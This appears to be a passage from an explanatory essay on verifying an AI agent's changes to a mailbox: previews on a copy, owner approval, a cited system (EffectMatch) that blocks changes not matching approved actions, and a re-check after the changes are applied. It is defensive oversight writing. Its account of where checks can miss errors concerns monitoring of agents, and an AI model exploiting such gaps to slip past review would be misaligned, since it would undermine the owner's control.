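The check also wouldn't report a missed invoice named scan0042.pdf, which only a broader search of the unchanged messages would find. A mistake in the rule could hide many errors at once, although the small groups and the sample might reveal some of them. An owner who has just found three errors might assume the program has caught everything and skip the sample.

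The best time to show the summary is before the changes become final. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions*, collects an agent's lasting changes inside a controlled boundary and compares them with what the application approved for that task. The result determines whether the changes take effect and whether later steps can go ahead. In tests on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct run and stopped every incorrect result. But the comparison is automatic, so the tests don't show how well a person would review a summary at that point.

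An agent could do something similar for the mailbox by applying the new labels to a copy and showing the owner the differences. After the owner approves them and the labels are applied to the real mailbox, the program should run the check again, because edits can fail even after a correct preview, as happened in one Wikidata upload. The second check doesn't need a new sample. It should list any messages that differ from the approved copy, and that list should be empty.
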